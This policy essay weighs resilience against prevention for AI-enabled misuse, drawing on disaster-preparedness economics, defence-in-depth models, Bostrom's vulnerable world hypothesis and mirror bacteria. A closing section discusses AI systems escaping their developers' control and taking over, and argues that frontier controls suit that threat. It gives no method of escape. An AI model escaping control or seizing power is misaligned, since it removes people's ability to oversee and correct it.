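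The same is true of OpenAI's $1 billion for essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that the offer starts with American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. If the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems split all of it equally, each would get about $20,000 worth of tools and advice. That could be very useful to a utility with an engineer to act on the advice.

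### What a dollar of preparation saves

The second International AI Safety Report found little evidence on how well resilience measures for AI work. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) relays a reason the report gives for the low spending on them: the benefits are spread across so many people that each organisation has too little reason to pay.

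Simons and colleagues try to make resilience measurable. They take a framework that scores a country on how vulnerable it is, how well it can cope with a shock, and how well it can adapt, and rework it to score what a company contributes to each. They try it on Microsoft's public documents about AI agents. Such scores can show which preparations a company claims to have made, but not how much harm those preparations would prevent.

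Research on natural disasters is much further ahead. The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American nonprofit, examined 23 years of federal grants for measures such as raising houses and moving them off flood plains. It estimated that $27 billion of spending saved $160 billion, or about $6 for each dollar. The return was about $7 for river floods and $3 for earthquakes. A 2019 World Bank study estimated that developing countries would save about $4 for each extra dollar spent making infrastructure more resilient, and that the benefits exceeded the costs in 96% of scenarios.

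Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra got a higher figure in 2009 by comparing American preparedness spending with the damage from later disasters. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of damage. They also found that voters rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for preparation, which helps explain why governments underspend on preparation.

Vaccine capacity is the closest case to catastrophic misuse. Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Tan estimated in 2023 that preparing to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months of a new virus appearing would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. They put the expected net gain at more than $500 billion, but that figure depends on how often they assume pandemics will happen, which nobody can know precisely even for natural ones.

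These returns probably overstate what the same money would achieve against attackers, who can move on to a weaker target. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million on security and avoids $6 million in expected losses, but half the attackers it discourages go on to do equal damage elsewhere. Society then saves only $3 million. This problem is smaller for defences that protect everyone, such as a vaccine or a patch to a widely used product. Disaster researchers can also estimate the chance of a flood from decades of records, but no such records exist for AI-assisted attacks.

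### Resilience as a national advantage

Governments may have a reason to pay for resilience even if no catastrophe comes. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can help a country compete. Other researchers had described competition over AI as five races: to develop the most advanced systems, use them throughout the economy, dominate the world market, apply them in the military, and avoid a large-scale disaster. Jackson thinks a country should judge its progress by the net benefit from AI, which is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, attacks and disruption.

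Suppose country A gets advanced AI two years before country B, gains $100 billion a year from it and loses $40 billion a year to such incidents. Country B gains the same $100 billion a year but loses only $20 billion. A is $120 billion ahead when B starts, but B closes the gap by $20 billion a year and catches up after six years. (These numbers are invented, and Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical too.) B would never catch up if A used its head start to grow faster or quickly learned to avoid the losses.

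Jackson borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Adding AI agents to such systems could make damaging incidents routine. Jackson mainly has in mind incidents that cost millions to billions of dollars each, well below the level of a national catastrophe. The argument is therefore a good reason to buy backups and train repair crews, but a much weaker guide to spending against an engineered pandemic, which may never happen and could cause a loss a thousand times larger.

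### Costs outside the budget

Some resilience measures require authorities to monitor people. Singapore introduced a contact-tracing app in 2020 and told residents it would use the data only against COVID-19. In January 2021 a minister admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police access to serious crimes, but people had already joined relying on the original promise. Defences against misuse create similar records. DNA suppliers have to keep their customers' details for years, and security software may log everything an employee does at work. Wastewater monitoring intrudes less, because one sample mixes the waste of thousands of people.

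Defensive research can also help attackers, because hiring more scientists to study dangerous pathogens means trusting more people with them. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent years developing anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker got both his skills and his material from work meant to protect people.

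Published results can be dangerous even when every scientist is trustworthy. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development started a $125 million project to find unknown animal viruses and work out which might infect people. The biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that attackers would learn what to make from a public list of the most dangerous ones. The agency ended the project early, in 2023. Funding air filters and respirators carries almost none of this risk, which is a reason to prefer it when the expected benefits are similar.

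Better defences may also encourage people to take more risks. The geographer Gilbert White observed in the 1940s that levees encouraged building on flood plains, so a flood high enough to overtop them did more damage. An AI developer could point to a country's new defences as a reason to release a model sooner. If the defences halve the damage from each attack but the earlier release doubles the number of attacks, the total damage is the same as before, even though society has paid for the defences.

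People don't always behave this way. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seatbelt laws in 2003 and found that the laws saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers became more careless. But drivers share the consequences of their own crashes, whereas most of the damage from a misused model falls on people outside the company that released it.

Simons and colleagues report that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. They raise the objection that such talk makes a technology seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust. The biggest private funders of resilience include OpenAI and Anthropic, which profit from releasing capable models. That is no reason to refuse their money, since companies that add to a risk ought to help pay to reduce it. A regulator could guard against false confidence by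 setting in advance the test results that defences must achieve before a release, and by giving no credit for money that a company has only pledged.

### Access, use, success and loss

A simple formula helps to compare the strategies:

expected loss = P(access) × P(use) × P(success) × L

P(access) is the chance that a dangerous group gets the capability. P(use) is the chance that it then attempts an attack, P(success) is the chance that the attempt works, and L is the size of the loss if it does. Prevention lowers P(access). Resilience can lower the other three, since deterrence makes an attempt less likely, hardening makes success less likely, and quick recovery reduces the loss.

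Suppose the chances for a given year are 50%, 10% and 20%, and a successful attack would cost $500 billion. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $500 billion = $5 billion. Halving any one of the four numbers cuts the expected loss by $2.5 billion, so it makes sense to start with whichever is cheapest to halve.

Halving the other number saves another $1.25 billion, and so does halving the first one again, but the second halving of the same number usually costs more. A government might spend a modest sum persuading the five leading developers to guard their models, and then find that controlling the next fifty requires inspections in a dozen countries. It would then probably do better to spend the next dollar on hospitals. This is the basic argument for doing some of both, and it holds even if one strategy is clearly better for the first few billion dollars.

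The formula also shows that each strategy makes the other less valuable at any given moment. If controls have already cut the chance of access from 50% to 5%, halving the chance of success saves $250 million instead of $2.5 billion. Someone who expects prevention to hold can therefore reasonably want to spend little on resilience, while someone who expects it to fail within a year would want to spend heavily now.

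### A year's work and a four-month buffer

The chance of access rises as a capability spreads, so the timing of a defence matters as much as its strength. In an invented example, attacks cost $20 billion a year once a capability is widely available. Hardening would halve this cost but takes 12 months from the capability's first appearance at the frontier. The adaptation buffer is only four months, at the short end of the measured range for cyberattacks.

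Attackers then have eight months before the systems are fully hardened, which costs 8/12 × $20 billion = $13.3 billion. If governments and developers delay the capability's spread by another six months, attackers have only two months, and the cost falls to $3.3 billion. The table extends the case to the first 24 months.

| Strategy | Months of attacks at full cost | Months of attacks at half cost | Total loss |
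|---|---|---|---|
| No further delay and no hardening | 20 | 0 | $33.3 billion |
| Six months' further delay | 14 | 0 | $23.3 billion |
| Hardening | 8 | 12 | $23.3 billion |
| Both | 2 | 12 | $13.3 billion |

Each measure saves $10 billion and the two together save $20 billion, so neither makes the other redundant. The delay saves money once, while hardening keeps saving $10 billion every year. But no amount of hardening that starts when the capability appears can help in the first year, and the delay covers most of that gap.

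A month's delay saves $1.67 billion while the systems are unhardened and half as much afterwards, so the case for a restriction is strongest before defenders finish the hardening. Restrictions also keep the model from people who would use it well. If those people would have gained more than $1.67 billion a month from it, even the first six months of extra delay would cost more than they save. Finishing the hardening a month sooner saves only $0.83 billion, but it doesn't keep the model from those users.

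The two strategies depend on each other much more if attackers can do most of their damage in a single attack. Suppose they attack once, as soon as they have the capability, and cause $20 billion of damage to unhardened systems or $10 billion to hardened ones. If hardening takes twelve months and the buffer is four months, hardening alone comes too late. A delay without hardening only postpones the loss. Hardening combined with a six-month delay also fails, because the attack comes in month ten. Hardening with an eight-month delay saves $10 billion. Defenders facing this kind of threat need to know how long their work will take, since a delay that falls slightly short could be worth almost nothing.

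Another reason some people want to restrict the best models is that defenders could then use them against attackers who have weaker ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Defenders might use one generation of models to stop break-ins planned with the previous one, or to develop vaccines against viruses that older models helped design. She treats this approach as one way to use the buffer.

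### Harm without recovery

Recovery is worth nothing if a society doesn't survive the attack. Suppose each attempt with some future weapon has a 2% chance of destroying civilisation. The chance of surviving 50 attempts is 0.98^50, or 36%. Defences that halve the risk per attempt raise this to 0.99^50, or 61%. That reduction would be a great achievement against most dangers, but here it still leaves about a two-in-five chance that civilisation is destroyed.

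| Chance of ruin per attempt | Chance of surviving 25 attempts | Chance of surviving 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 36% |
| 1% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% |

To survive 50 attempts with 95% confidence, defenders would have to cut the 2% risk per attempt twentyfold. If the risk stayed at 2%, they could allow no more than two attempts. Prevention matters much more here because it reduces the number of attempts, and defenders would have no chance to learn from a failure. The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally dangerous, but defenders who survived the first few might improve, and so might the attackers.

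Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg studied how to divide effort against risks of this size in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They describe three layers of defence: prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. (Their "prevention" is broader than the term as used here, since it would include DNA screening.) Humanity dies out only if all three layers fail, so the chance of extinction is the product of each layer's chance of failing once the layers before it have failed.

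If each of the three layers has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any layer's failure rate halves that chance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three, because the first improvements to a neglected layer tend to be cheap. For a pandemic, the last layer might include isolated refuges and ways of growing food if trade collapsed. Refuges would not protect the billions of people outside them, so a government that also cares about catastrophes short of extinction would put more into the first two layers than the formula alone implies.

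The layers can also weaken together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss risk factors, conditions that damage several defences but do not themselves threaten extinction. A war between great powers could make an engineered pandemic more likely, stop countries from sharing vaccines, and cut off food supplies. If the chance of failure rose from 10% to 30% in each of the three layers, the chance of extinction would rise 27-fold, from 0.1% to 2.7%.

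### The vulnerable world and total surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if no such layers worked against a new technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Cities would soon be destroyed even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy one.

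Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation changes fundamentally. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and no authority can reliably solve the world's worst cooperation problems. He thinks states might need extremely effective preventive policing to survive a technology that anyone could use to cause such devastation. He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags. He discusses the dangers of such a system at length and doesn't call for building it now.

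The main objection is that the tags could lead to a catastrophe as bad as the one they are meant to prevent. Whoever controlled them could identify every opponent, so a tyranny that got hold of them might never end. A government might decide to accept that risk if it knew that a technology that would by default destroy civilization was coming, but nobody knows whether such a technology is possible.

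Total surveillance might also work badly. If one person in ten million were planning such an attack, the world's eight billion people would include about 800 plotters. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year would raise eight million false alarms a year, or 10,000 for each plotter. Surveillance would also do little about a government that ran its own weapons programme.

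Buterin's answer is to change which technologies arrive first, so that defences already exist when dangerous inventions appear. This would work against many grey balls but, by definition, not against a black one. The two positions differ mostly over how common black balls are. Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution. She asks those who want only a short delay to say so plainly, because onlookers otherwise assume they want a permanent, invasive regime.

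### Mirror life

Biologists have already proposed never making one dangerous invention, mirror bacteria. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, as gloves do, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect it. The viruses and other predators that limit the numbers of natural bacteria might not be able to attack it either.

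Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The scientists who assessed the risk, several of whom had been working towards mirror life, thought one was probably at least a decade away. They considered defences, including mirror-image antibiotics. Drugs might save some patients, but no one could treat the wild plants and animals that the bacteria would also infect. The scientists therefore recommended that nobody try to create mirror life, and that funders refuse to support such work, unless convincing evidence emerges that it would be safe.

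The danger is uncertain because a mirror bacterium could digest few natural nutrients, so it might grow too slowly to spread. The scientists think some bacteria could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, but the only conclusive test would be to build a mirror bacterium, and the harm from a mistake could be permanent.

Prevention has unusually good prospects here because few laboratories have the necessary skills, and those that do would need years to finish the work. Stopping would also give up little, since most of the expected medical benefit comes from individual mirror molecules, which the scientists would let researchers continue to make. Toner's point about falling costs still applies. The second mirror bacterium would be much easier to make than the first, so the prohibition has to come before anyone succeeds.

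By contrast, many companies can build an AI model that finds software flaws, millions of people have good uses for it, and defenders can repair most of what it helps attackers break. A ban would do far more harm and achieve less, so prevention is better used to gain time for hardening software. Engineered viruses fall in between. Screening, clean air and vaccines could stop some outbreaks, but slowly and at high cost, which justifies longer restrictions on the few AI capabilities that matter most for making viruses.

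### AI takeover

Toner excludes one irreversible danger from her argument, the possibility that AI systems themselves take control from people. Societies have usually adapted when criminals got new tools, but they have no experience with machines smarter and more capable than people.

A buffer also suits this danger poorly, because a system that escaped its developer's control would probably be one of the newest and strongest, and the danger could begin before anyone outside the company had heard of it. Controlling frontier systems is also more practical than controlling a fixed level of capability. Toner therefore finds some of Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals promising against this danger, including chip export controls and hardware features that could help the United States and China verify an agreement.

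She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation worry about takeover at least as much as misuse, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. If so, their case for restricting frontier models might be stronger if they argued from the danger of takeover, since the policy fits that danger better.

Toner doesn't claim that resilience would be enough if progress were very fast. She writes "I don't particularly like our chances" about a scenario in which several new kinds of attack arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval, international crises and AI systems that people struggle to control.
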